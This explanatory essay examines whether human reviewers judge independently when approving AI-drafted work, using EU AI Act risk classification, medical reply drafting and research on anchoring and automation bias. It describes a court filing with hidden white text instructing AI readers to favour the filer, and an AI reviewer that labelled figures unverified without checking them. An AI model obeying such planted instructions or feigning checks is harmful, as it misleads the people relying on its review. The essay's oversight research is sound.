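# Do human approval gates exercise independent judgment when an AI drafted what is approved?

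## What is an approval gate, and how would one know that the approver judges independently?

An approval gate is a step at which work cannot proceed until a named person, the reviewer, accepts it. Companies require such approval for contracts, payments and regulatory filings, and public agencies require it for decisions on benefits and permits. The reviewer can accept, change or reject the work, which is usually someone else's. The drafter who prepared it may be a junior colleague, a client's management or, increasingly, an AI.

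An AI can read several hundred pages and write a conclusion and a fluent summary within minutes. The reviewer's approval may then be the only human contribution to the decision, and its value depends on what the reviewer does before approving.

### A compliance officer and a one-page summary

Suppose a European software company plans to sell employers a tool for handling job applications. Before the launch, someone has to decide whether the tool is "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, because the Act attaches many duties to that label. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk system. But according to the Commission's *Article 6* page, a system in a listed area can be exempt from the label if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already finished, detects patterns in past human decisions, or does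 preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people can never be exempt.

The company gives the question to an AI, which reads the file on the planned tool, drafts the classification "not high-risk" and adds a one-page summary. A compliance officer reads the summary and approves the classification.

The one-page assessment has the right headings. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an assessment of this kind should contain the tool's intended purpose, the reason it falls into a high-risk area, the exemption claimed and the grounds for it, and an explanation of why the tool does not profile anyone. But the officer has not opened any of the documents in the longer file, which holds the technical documentation, the instructions for use, the sales material and the draft contracts. The Commission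 reads the Act to mean that a system's intended purpose follows from all these materials together. A line in the terms of service that rules out high-risk uses therefore does not help a company whose product presentation promotes them.

There could be two versions of the file. In version A, the tool converts CVs into a uniform format and files them by the job applied for, which may well count as a narrow procedural task. In version B, it also scores each applicant's fit for the job. The European Commission does not accept scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, or a specific evaluation of a case as merely preparatory. Scoring a person's suitability from personal data is also very likely profiling. So the tool in version A plausibly qualifies for the exemption and the tool in version B is high-risk, but a careless AI could produce the same page from either file.

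A draft can go wrong in two ways. The first is an error of commission, which is a false statement in the draft, such as "the tool does not score applicants" when the technical documentation describes a score. Bad legal reasoning also counts, even when it sounds reasonable. For example, a draft might say "A recruiter takes the final decision, so the tool is not high-risk", but the European Commission's position is that a provider cannot lower a system's risk class simply by adding a requirement for human involvement.

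An error of omission leaves a material fact out of the draft. Suppose the summary describes the format conversion correctly but leaves out the scoring. The officer could check every sentence against the file, find each one true, and still approve a wrong classification. Omissions are harder to catch than false sentences because the draft gives the reviewer nothing to look up, so the reviewer has to search the file without knowing what to look for.

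Sometimes the reviewer cannot see text that the AI reads. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Connecticut case in which a man representing himself put tiny white text on the white pages of his filings. Most of the hidden lines were instructions for any AI processing the filings to side with him. The court was not using AI, so they had no effect. But a supplier could hide the same kind of text in the compliance file, and the drafting AI would then receive instructions that the officer could not see.

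Even a good check protects an organisation only if the organisation then uses the approved version. Hopkins also describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The court nevertheless received the uncorrected draft.

### What the law asks for

Organisations use approval gates partly to catch mistakes and partly so that a person answers for the result. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, notes that US states such as Maryland and Texas are building human review obligations into their public-sector AI frameworks. He worries that policymakers will mistake the presence of a human for human judgment.

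In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

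Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty to make people aware of this bias as a mere notification requirement, met by a paragraph in the manual. They read the word "effectively" as requiring measures that make over-reliance less likely. That seems the better reading, because making people aware of a bias has little point if their decisions stay the same.

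As of December 2026, much of the Act applies, but Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The company in the example is therefore preparing for a rule that will apply in a year.

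Article 14 would not govern the compliance officer's gate either. The drafting AI classifies products, not people, so it is probably not a high-risk system, and the officer's approval is a voluntary internal control. But if the officer approves "not high-risk", the high-risk duties no longer apply to the recruitment tool, including the duty to make it overseeable by the recruiters who will use it. A weak check by the officer can therefore remove the requirement for a check by the recruiters, unless a market surveillance authority later investigates the classification. The authority can order corrections, and can impose penalties if it finds that the company misclassified the tool to get around the rules.

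### Independence and agreement

Independent judgment, as the term is used here, means a verdict that follows the underlying evidence and would differ if the evidence differed, whatever the draft contains. Write V(E, D) for the verdict a reviewer reaches with evidence E and draft D. The definition then has two parts:

- Keep the draft and swap the file. V should change whenever the correct classification changes.
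- Keep the file and swap the draft. V should stay the same.

An officer can agree with the AI's draft and still judge independently. For example, an officer with version A of the file might open the technical documentation, find a format converter and approve "not high-risk". Another officer might approve the same draft without opening anything. Both approvals leave the same entry in the log. The officers differ in what they would have done with version B, which the log doesn't record.

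Under this definition, reviewers can use the draft and still judge independently. If the summary cites page 40 of the technical documentation and the officer reads that page, the verdict rests on the evidence. An officer who reflexively rejects every AI draft is not judging independently, because he or she gives the file as little attention as one who accepts them all. Laux and Ruschemeier warn of this overcorrection, which harms the organisation that uses the AI and the people its decisions affect.

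A draft can be wrong only if there is a right answer, and sometimes the right answer is unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. Ten women and ten men apply for a job, and an AI system selects three women and four men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% that the system's provider has set as its fairness threshold. With numbers this small, a reviewer could reasonably see no unfairness, and EU discrimination law does not bind the reviewer to the provider's threshold anyway. Risk classification can be similarly unclear. The Commission's guidelines are a draft, they will not be binding when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Some drafts are plainly wrong, as in version B of the file. But where two careful officers could differ, a reviewer's failure to object is only weak evidence that the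 reviewer did not judge independently.

### Auditors as a precedent

Auditors have worked under this arrangement since long before anyone reviewed AI drafts. A company's management prepares the financial statements, and an outside auditor examines them and gives an opinion on whether they are fairly stated. The auditor therefore starts from management's conclusion and tests it largely with client-prepared evidence, meaning figures and explanations that the audited company supplies.

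Auditors record what they tested, found and concluded in a file known as the workpapers. A more senior auditor reviews the workpapers and signs them off before the firm issues its opinion. An audit therefore contains two approval gates. The auditor reviews management's numbers, and the senior auditor reviews a junior's work on them. A regulator's inspectors may later select the file and examine whether the recorded work supports the opinion. The compliance officer's company may well lack this kind of outside check.

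### The approval rate

Most organisations that run a gate can easily count how often reviewers approve. The number is tempting and nearly useless.

If 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, a reviewer who catches 30% of the wrong ones stops 15 and approves 35. If the same reviewer also mistakenly rejects 1% of the 950 good drafts, which is 9 or 10 of them, the overall approval rate is about 97.5%. A perfect reviewer would reject only the 50 wrong drafts, for an approval rate of 95%. A manager who saw only these rates would see little difference between the two reviewers, even though the first lets through 70% of the errors and the second lets through none.

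| Reviewer | Wrong drafts caught (of 50) | Good drafts rejected (of 950) | Approval rate | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50 |
| Catches 30%, wrongly rejects 1% | 15 | 9.5 | about 97.5% | 35 |
| Rejects one draft in twenty at random | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95% | 47.5 |
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |

The reviewer who rejects at random has the same approval rate as the perfect reviewer but lets through almost as many errors as one who approves everything.

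In general, with p for the share of drafts that are wrong, c for the catch rate (the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects or rejects) and f for the share of good drafts that the reviewer rejects:

approval rate = 1 − [p × c + (1 − p) × f]

That is one equation with three unknowns. Even if the company knows that p is 5%, an approval rate of 97.5% is consistent with any catch rate from zero (with f at about 2.6%) to 50% (with f at zero). Only 950 drafts deserve approval, so a reviewer who approves 975 must have let at least 25 errors through. But the company can calculate this lower bound only if it knows p, and learning p requires checking the drafts properly, which was the reviewer's job.

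Independent review becomes harder to detect as the AI's drafts improve. If only 1% of drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and a rubber-stamping one approves 100%, a difference too small to see on a dashboard.

### Better measures

The edit rate is the share of drafts that reviewers change before approving. A high rate does not show that reviewers changed anything important, since an officer can correct the commas in a summary and leave its conclusion alone. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because good drafts need few edits. BIICL's *No Walkovers*, an essay by Rowena Rodrigues on AI-assisted human rights impact assessments, asks for a more useful record of whether the reviewer agreed with the AI, on what evidence, and what the final decision was. A later reader could use this record to tell whether the reviewer changed the substance of a draft or only its punctuation.

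If the officer approves ninety seconds after the draft arrives, that is enough to show that the officer has not read the technical documentation. A gap of forty minutes doesn't show that the officer read it, because the window may have been open over lunch. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the time stamps on oversight decisions for signs of inattention. They add that a single decision will rarely show automation bias, so one would want the times for a whole run of approvals. A log of which documents the officer opened would be better evidence.

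To measure the catch rate directly, an organisation can use seeded errors, mistakes that it plants on purpose in drafts that reviewers then handle as usual. Because the organisation planted the mistake, it knows the right answer. This comes closest to the evidence Hopkins asks for, that reviewers notice plausible mistakes during their normal working day. Experiments on AI drafts use the same idea. The details of the planting matter a great deal:

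- Omissions need seeding as well as false statements. A reviewer who spots every invented figure may still miss a deleted fact.
- Timing matters. Spatola recommends testing whether people can detect failures after repeated exposure to the system, which for the compliance officer would mean after months of good drafts and not on the first morning.
- A handful of seeds gives a very rough answer. If a reviewer finds 6 of 20, the estimate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%.
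- Good drafts have to be in the count too. Otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%.

Comparing reviewers who receive different drafts of the same case is the most direct test of the definition above because, unlike seeding errors, it doesn't require a known right answer. Suppose 100 officers receive the same file. Half of them, chosen at random, get a draft that concludes "not high-risk", and the other half get one that concludes "high-risk". If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second decide "not high-risk", the gap of 60 percentage points is, apart from chance, the effect of the draft, since the file was identical. Reviewers who judged independently would show no gap, whichever classification is correct.

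The design yields a result only for the group, so it cannot identify which officers followed the draft. A gap of zero could also come from officers who call everything high-risk out of habit. Ruling that out requires swapping the file as well and checking whether the verdicts change.

Where judgments are numbers, researchers can measure the pull of a draft on one person. They ask for an initial judgment, show the advice, and ask for a final judgment:

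weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

Say the officer reads the file before seeing the AI's draft and puts the tool's risk at 70 out of 100. The draft gives 30, and the officer settles on 40. The weight is (40 − 70) / (30 − 70) = 0.75, so the officer moved three quarters of the way to the draft's number. A weight of 0 means the draft had no effect, and 1 means the officer adopted its number. The weight is undefined if the officer and the draft start from the same number, because the denominator is then zero. A high weight may be sensible, for example if the draft included something from the file that the officer had overlooked.

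A more serious problem for approval gates is that the formula requires an initial judgment, and the officer in the running example never forms one because the draft is the first thing the officer sees. Any anchoring, the pull of a first number or conclusion on a later judgment, has already happened by the time the officer forms a view, so there is no earlier judgment to compare it with.

Blind re-performance supplies the missing comparison by having a second officer, who has not seen the draft, repeat the classification from the source file. Hopkins describes lawyers doing something similar in a case where AI-generated court transcripts carried the name and signature of a real transcriber who had not made them. Opposing counsel obtained an independent transcript, compared the two and found 39 discrepancies, then contacted the transcriber. They probably would not have found those discrepancies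 by rereading the suspect transcript, however carefully.

Re-performance gives up the time that the AI saved, so an organisation would normally do it on a sample. Suppose that in a sample of 100 files, the blind officers reach the AI's classification in 85 and the officers at the gate approve it in 99. Something in the draft accounts for most of those 14 extra approvals, but it may have pointed to evidence that the blind officers overlooked, so someone has to check the 14 files.

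## Why does reading a finished draft change the reader's judgment?

Officers who see the AI's draft may approve more files than officers who don't, for two reasons that call for different remedies. The draft may bias them, so that they misread the evidence or look for it in the wrong places. Or they may reasonably decide that reading the file isn't worth the hours it takes.

### Starting from someone else's conclusion

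The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. Participants could see that the number was irrelevant, but their median estimate was 25 when the wheel gave 10 and 45 when it gave 65.

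Their explanation is that people start from the number in front of them, adjust it, and stop too soon. They also gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little from there.

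Insufficient adjustment does more damage when the answer is a yes or a no. Suppose an officer with version B of the file, where the recruitment tool also scores applicants, reads a passage about "match values" and grows less sure of the draft's "not high-risk". Unless the doubt is strong enough to reverse that answer, the officer approves the draft unchanged. Unlike the wheel, an AI's draft carries some information, so it is reasonable to give it some weight, and the bias is giving it too much. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of people who write audio descriptions of video, notes a similar risk that editors may accept flawed machine text or modify it lightly when they ought to reconstruct it.

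People are bad at ignoring what they already know, so a manager who tells officers to read the draft and then form their own view of the file is asking for something difficult. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber named this problem in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). They asked people who knew some companies' actual earnings to predict the forecasts of people who did not. The informed participants guessed too close to the actual figures, although they would have earned more by ignoring what they knew. Accounting researchers have looked for the same effect in auditors. An officer who already believes that the tool is a format converter is likely to read "match value" as a formatting detail.

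### Checking what cannot fail

Even an officer who opens the file has to decide what to look for. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave students in Nairobi a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Each card has a number on one side and a colour on the other, and the four visible sides are 3, 8, green and brown. The students had to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every even card is green on the back. The right cards are 8 and brown, because only an even number paired with brown breaks the rule. Only 14% of the students chose exactly those two. A common mistake is to turn over the green card, which cannot break the rule whatever is on its back.

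The officer makes the same mistake by checking the sentence "the tool converts CVs into a uniform format" against the passage on format conversion, which is in both versions of the file. To refute "not high-risk", the officer would have to look for anything else the tool does with applicants.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI coding agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have revealed the problem. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero. Across 71 tasks with a hidden defect, participants checked beyond the mandatory automatic test in 65, but they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35.

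Checking is easier when the material is familiar. When Enke and colleagues rewrote the card puzzle as a check on under-age drinking in a bar, 57% of the students solved it. An officer who has already caught a supplier hiding a scoring feature may likewise know where to look.

### Fluent text and trusted machines

Reber and Schwarz, in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. An AI's summary reads smoothly whether or not it is right, so an officer who takes smooth prose as a sign of careful work will approve wrong drafts with some confidence.

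*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) studied a task closer to an approval gate. Authors who edited scientific abstracts changed the AI-written ones less than the human-written ones, and felt more confident in their edits when they did not know the source. The difference came mainly from qualities of the text such as readability, and their prior beliefs about AI mattered little. Well-written text needs fewer edits, which weakens this as evidence that the draft changed their judgment. Authors with doctorates went against the average and edited the AI-written abstracts more.

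A summary can also be persuasive because its sentences agree with each other. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people predict a student's final grades more confidently from a first year of straight Bs than from a mixture of As and Cs. Consistent information raises confidence even when the consistency comes only from redundancy. Ten sentences in an AI's summary may agree because one system wrote them from one reading of the file. If that reading missed the scoring, the officer sees ten sentences that seem to confirm the same mistake.

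Automation bias can stop the officer from opening the file at all. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a flight simulation a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. These participants monitored their instruments less well than participants without an aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed some of its wrong recommendations even though other instruments contradicted them. These results predict that an officer at the company who would have read the technical documentation before the AI arrived now reads only the summary.

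### When errors are rare

Reviewers of good drafts may also miss mistakes because the mistakes are rare, and people searching for something rare often miss it when it appears. Early experiments on vigilance used signals that soon vanished, but as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. Experiments on visual search are therefore the better comparison for draft review, since a draft also stays in front of its reviewer. Still, finding a shape in an X-ray is quite different from finding a mistake in a legal argument.

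Expert readers of mammograms missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe presented them in a set with many cancers, according to HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs assessed millions of searches in which players looked for illegal items. The players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

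Researchers disagree about the cause. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) describes two possible explanations, that searchers need stronger evidence before they call something a target or that they give up too early. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* favours the first explanation for dynamic search tasks. The compliance officer could stop before reaching the passage on match values, or could read it and see no problem because they need stronger evidence. Making the officer read more pages would not help much in the second case.

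In the coding experiment, participants' attention may have faded after a single correct task. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure by the agent, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the result is suggestive at best. But it fits what a regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

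### Why omissions are a special case

All of these mechanisms do more harm when the draft leaves something out. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, discusses AI-drafted court filings that fail to mention a controlling precedent. Nothing in such a filing points to the missing case, so a reviewer can find it only by redoing the research the AI was supposed to do. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot meet a lawyer's duty here "even in principle".

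People judge a risk by the problems they can imagine, and Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may grossly underestimate a risk if some dangers do not come to mind. A reviewer who reads a summary that describes only format conversion will mostly think of formatting problems. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) similarly predicts that, in medicine, automation bias will keep a clinician from independently recovering a finding that an AI left out.

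Williams's conclusion is slightly too strong. If a form requires the drafter to state whether the tool scores applicants, an AI that overlooked the scoring must either leave the line blank or write something false, and the officer can check either. The form therefore turns an omission into an error of commission, but only for omissions that the form's author anticipated. To catch the rest, the officer has to redo the classification from the file.

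### When checking does not pay

An officer with none of these biases might still approve drafts without reading the file. Checking is worth the officer's time only if

p × d × L > k

where p is the chance that the draft is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, L is what an approved error costs the officer, and k is the cost of the check.

Suppose that reclassifying the tool from the file takes 120 minutes and catches 80% of wrong drafts, and that each wrong approval eventually requires 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, of remedial work from the officer. If 5% of drafts are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 6,000 = 240 minutes, twice the time it takes. If only 0.5% are wrong, the check still takes 120 minutes but saves an average of 24.

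| Wrong drafts | Expected saving from a check | Cost of a check | Does the officer check? | Errors let through per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 240 minutes | 120 minutes | Yes | 10 |
| 2% | 96 minutes | 120 minutes | No | 20 |
| 0.5% | 24 minutes | 120 minutes | No | 5 |

So better drafts can reduce the catch rate from 80% to zero without any bias. At an error rate of 0.5% this is fairly harmless, since fewer errors get through than before. The middle row is more troubling, because twice as many errors reach the company's records even though the AI's error rate has fallen from 5% to 2%. This happens because the officer has reasonably stopped checking.

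A decision that is sensible for the officer may be bad for the company. If a wrong classification loses the company 1,000 hours, a check is worth 240 minutes to it even at an error rate of 0.5%. The officer's share of the loss may also be much smaller than I have assumed. If only one wrong approval in ten is discovered, L falls to 600 minutes and checking is no longer worth the officer's time, even at an error rate of 5%.

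By this arithmetic, omissions are the errors most likely to go unchecked, because they take a long time to find. Suppose 1% of drafts are wrong, half of them because of a false sentence, and the officer can find every false sentence in 20 minutes by looking up each claim. This check saves 30 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. Reading the whole file takes 120 minutes and saves only 48. The officer therefore verifies every sentence but never looks for what is missing.

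### "Counting the Bandages"

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, develops this reasoning into a model in which the reviewer chooses how long to check. If the draft contains a defect, the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Each further minute therefore achieves less than the last. The reviewer should stop once the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered defect has fallen to

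q† = κ / (c − R)

where c is the cost of a defect that gets through, whoever pays it, and R is the cost of repairing one that the reviewer finds. In Lijo's worked example κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%.

When 5% of drafts are wrong, this reviewer checks for about 9 minutes and lets defects through in 0.85% of drafts. When 10% are wrong, the reviewer checks for about 12 minutes and still lets 0.85% through, because the stopping point is the same. When 0.5% are wrong, the risk is already below the threshold, so the reviewer checks nothing and lets 0.5% through.

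Lijo draws four predictions about anyone who checks someone else's draft:

- Checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate, so an improvement from 10% to 1% saves as many minutes as one from 1% to 0.1%, provided checking still pays.
- Among reviewers who know the true error rate and still check, better drafts do not reduce the share of defects that get through.
- Drafts that are easier to verify, for example because they cite sources, reduce both errors and total time.
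- Reviewers who overestimate the drafter work faster and let more errors through.

The exact formulas depend on the assumed search curve, but the prediction about overestimating the drafter holds for any curve. With Lijo's numbers and a high enough error rate, overestimating the drafter's reliability loses more time than underestimating it by the same factor. A reviewer who thinks the drafter is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra defects are counted. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about 7 minutes.

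Lijo tested the predictions about checking effort and over-trust on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer received one-page briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and could look up the original figures one at a time. Some briefs contained one planted error. In the prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it almost always checked either everything or nothing. At 2%, it looked up nothing in three quarters of its reviews. At 10% and above, it always checked all nine figures.

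Lijo then told the reviewing model that 3% of drafts were wrong, when the true rate was 30%. The model made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs. None got through when it knew the true rate. Warning the model to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, it described the figure as unverified but didn't check anything.

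Lijo cautions that the experiment is not direct evidence about people. The AI's prompt listed its costs, and the AI did the arithmetic. The compliance officer has no such list, gets tired, and may not know how often the drafts are wrong.

### Telling bias from economy of effort

Raising the stakes is one way to separate the explanations. An officer who skips checks because they aren't worth the effort should check more, and catch more errors, when errors have worse consequences. Enke and colleagues ran a strong version of this test on anchoring. Each student's anchor came from digits of their phone number and birth year, so it was plainly irrelevant. The bonus for a correct estimate was either $1.30 or $130, and the larger bonus exceeded a typical month's income for these students. Students spent 24% more time on the questions when offered the larger bonus, but with either bonus, an anchor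 60 points higher raised estimates by about 30 points. Enke and colleagues conclude that this rejects a model in which anchoring is a rational way to save effort.

I would not extend that conclusion to the whole approval gate. The students had nothing to look up, so they could use extra time only to think, whereas the compliance officer can use it to open the file. Higher stakes might well lead the officer to read the technical documentation without removing the draft's influence on how the officer interprets it. Similarly, in the search experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

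Several participants in the coding study told Dissanayake and colleagues that they check more when a task is important, and one said the experimental tasks had felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. The participants' confidence is harder to explain as a choice to save effort. In 79% of the cases where they missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Someone who knowingly skips a check should be less sure of the result, unless they believe errors are very rare, but the agent's first attempt was wrong in two thirds of the tasks in this experiment.

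That points to a third possibility, that reviewers weigh costs and benefits sensibly but start from a wrong estimate of the AI's error rate. Lijo raises it when discussing an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants with GPT-4 worked faster than a control group but were wrong more often on a task the model handled badly. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or they may have had too little at stake to bother checking. It isn't possible to tell which from the published data, but researchers could find out by varying the stakes or by telling some consultants how often the model fails at that task.

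The most direct evidence is whether the reviewer had the decisive fact in view. Lijo's AI reviewer corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed one, so it failed only when it hadn't looked up such a line. The human participants missed or failed to fix 43 hidden defects. In 34 of those cases they had never produced evidence that would reveal the defect, but in five they had the evidence on the screen and misread it. For the compliance officer, one could combine the document log with the swapped-draft test. If officers who all opened the page on scoring still reach different verdicts depending on which draft they received, saving effort cannot be the whole explanation.

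If officers are skipping checks to save effort, the company can make checking easier with page references, increase the consequences for officers of wrong approvals, or tell them the true error rate. If the draft biases how officers read the file, these measures will get them to look at the evidence but not to judge it independently. In that case, the company would do better to have them record a view before they see the draft.

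If errors are so rare and do so little harm that checking isn't worthwhile for anyone, the company could drop the gate, but it would first need to know the error rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the 0.85% in Lijo's example, someone would have to check 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors.

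## How often do reviewers catch errors in what an AI drafted or proposed?

In experiments that planted errors in an AI's work, reviewers caught from about 14% to more than 80% of them. Professional training doesn't explain the range, since doctors in one experiment did worse than online workers did on the easier parts of another.

### Doctors and drafted replies

More than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A doctor reads each draft, edits it if necessary and sends it, so this is an approval gate in everyday use.

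In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), reported in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages, four of which contained a significant error. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one physician corrected all four.

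One draft misspelled a medicine's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, both errors of commission. The other two drafts each missed an emergency. One failed to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and the other treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. These are closer to errors of omission, because the replies lack the warning the patient needs.

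Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the missed diabetic emergency, but they did little better on the other errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with each one, so at most seven caught any given error. The experiment therefore gives little sign that omissions are harder to catch. With only 20 physicians, it could hardly have shown a difference, since five catches out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 49%. These omissions were also unusually easy to check, because the physicians had the patient's message in front of them, whereas the compliance officer would have to find the scoring feature in a long file.

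Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% of all the physicians must have edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that used its edit rate to measure careful review would have counted those physicians as careful.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 good drafts made them less vigilant. The problem could be worse in a clinic if real drafts are wrong less often than four times in 18, because people tend to miss rare errors.

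However, no patient was at risk in the simulation, and doctors in real clinics do not seem to approve drafts without checking them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes live pilots in which clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers Tai-Seale and colleagues' live study of 10,679 replies. Physicians with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. In the examples, they kept the AI's pleasantries but made substantive changes to the rest.

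That is hard to reconcile with rubber-stamping, but it doesn't show how often reviewers catch errors. Nobody planted errors in these pilots, and many of Biro's physicians also edited drafts without removing the error. Some of the extra reading time may be the time it takes to read the draft.

The best result in medicine comes from speech recognition. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of tools that write clinical notes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer who took part in the consultation, or who can play the recording, knows what the note should contain. Some errors are also obvious, as when one system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes.

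Newer tools summarise the conversation as well as transcribing it, so omissions are a problem again. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI tools invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in their notes and left out clinically relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. An invented sentence was more likely to be dangerous than an omission.

### Errors in plain sight

The medical studies cannot show whether reviewers failed to look at the evidence or looked and misjudged it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, came closer to separating the two by putting everything the reviewer needed on one screen. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company report, the rules for which figures count, and a figure that the researchers had prepared but presented as extracted from the table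 by an AI. Each participant checked ten figures, but only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the suggestion garbled a number, for example by confusing two digits, and about 77% of those in which it gave a real number from the wrong cell of the table. But they caught 31% of the errors that only someone who understood the rules could see. The rules required, for instance, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount.

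The low figure probably reflects a poor understanding of the rules rather than deference to the AI. In another table, the suggested figure for BlackBerry was correct, but recognizing this required knowing the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly. If they had been deferring to the AI, they would have accepted it. Not understanding the rules would explain why they rejected this good suggestion and accepted the bad one in the other table.

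The compliance officer has to do both kinds of check. Confirming that the summary quotes page 40 accurately is like comparing digits. Deciding whether a "match value" amounts to profiling requires understanding the AI Act, and an officer who doesn't understand it could read the right page and still approve the wrong classification.

Because every participant saw a suggestion, the experiment can't show how many would have made the same mistakes unaided. Participants judged only about two thirds of the seven suggestions correctly, while someone who rejected all of them would have scored 57%.

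Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Half of the participants only had to mark it as incorrect, and the other half also had to enter the right value. The second group let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, and its raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for participants' characteristics.

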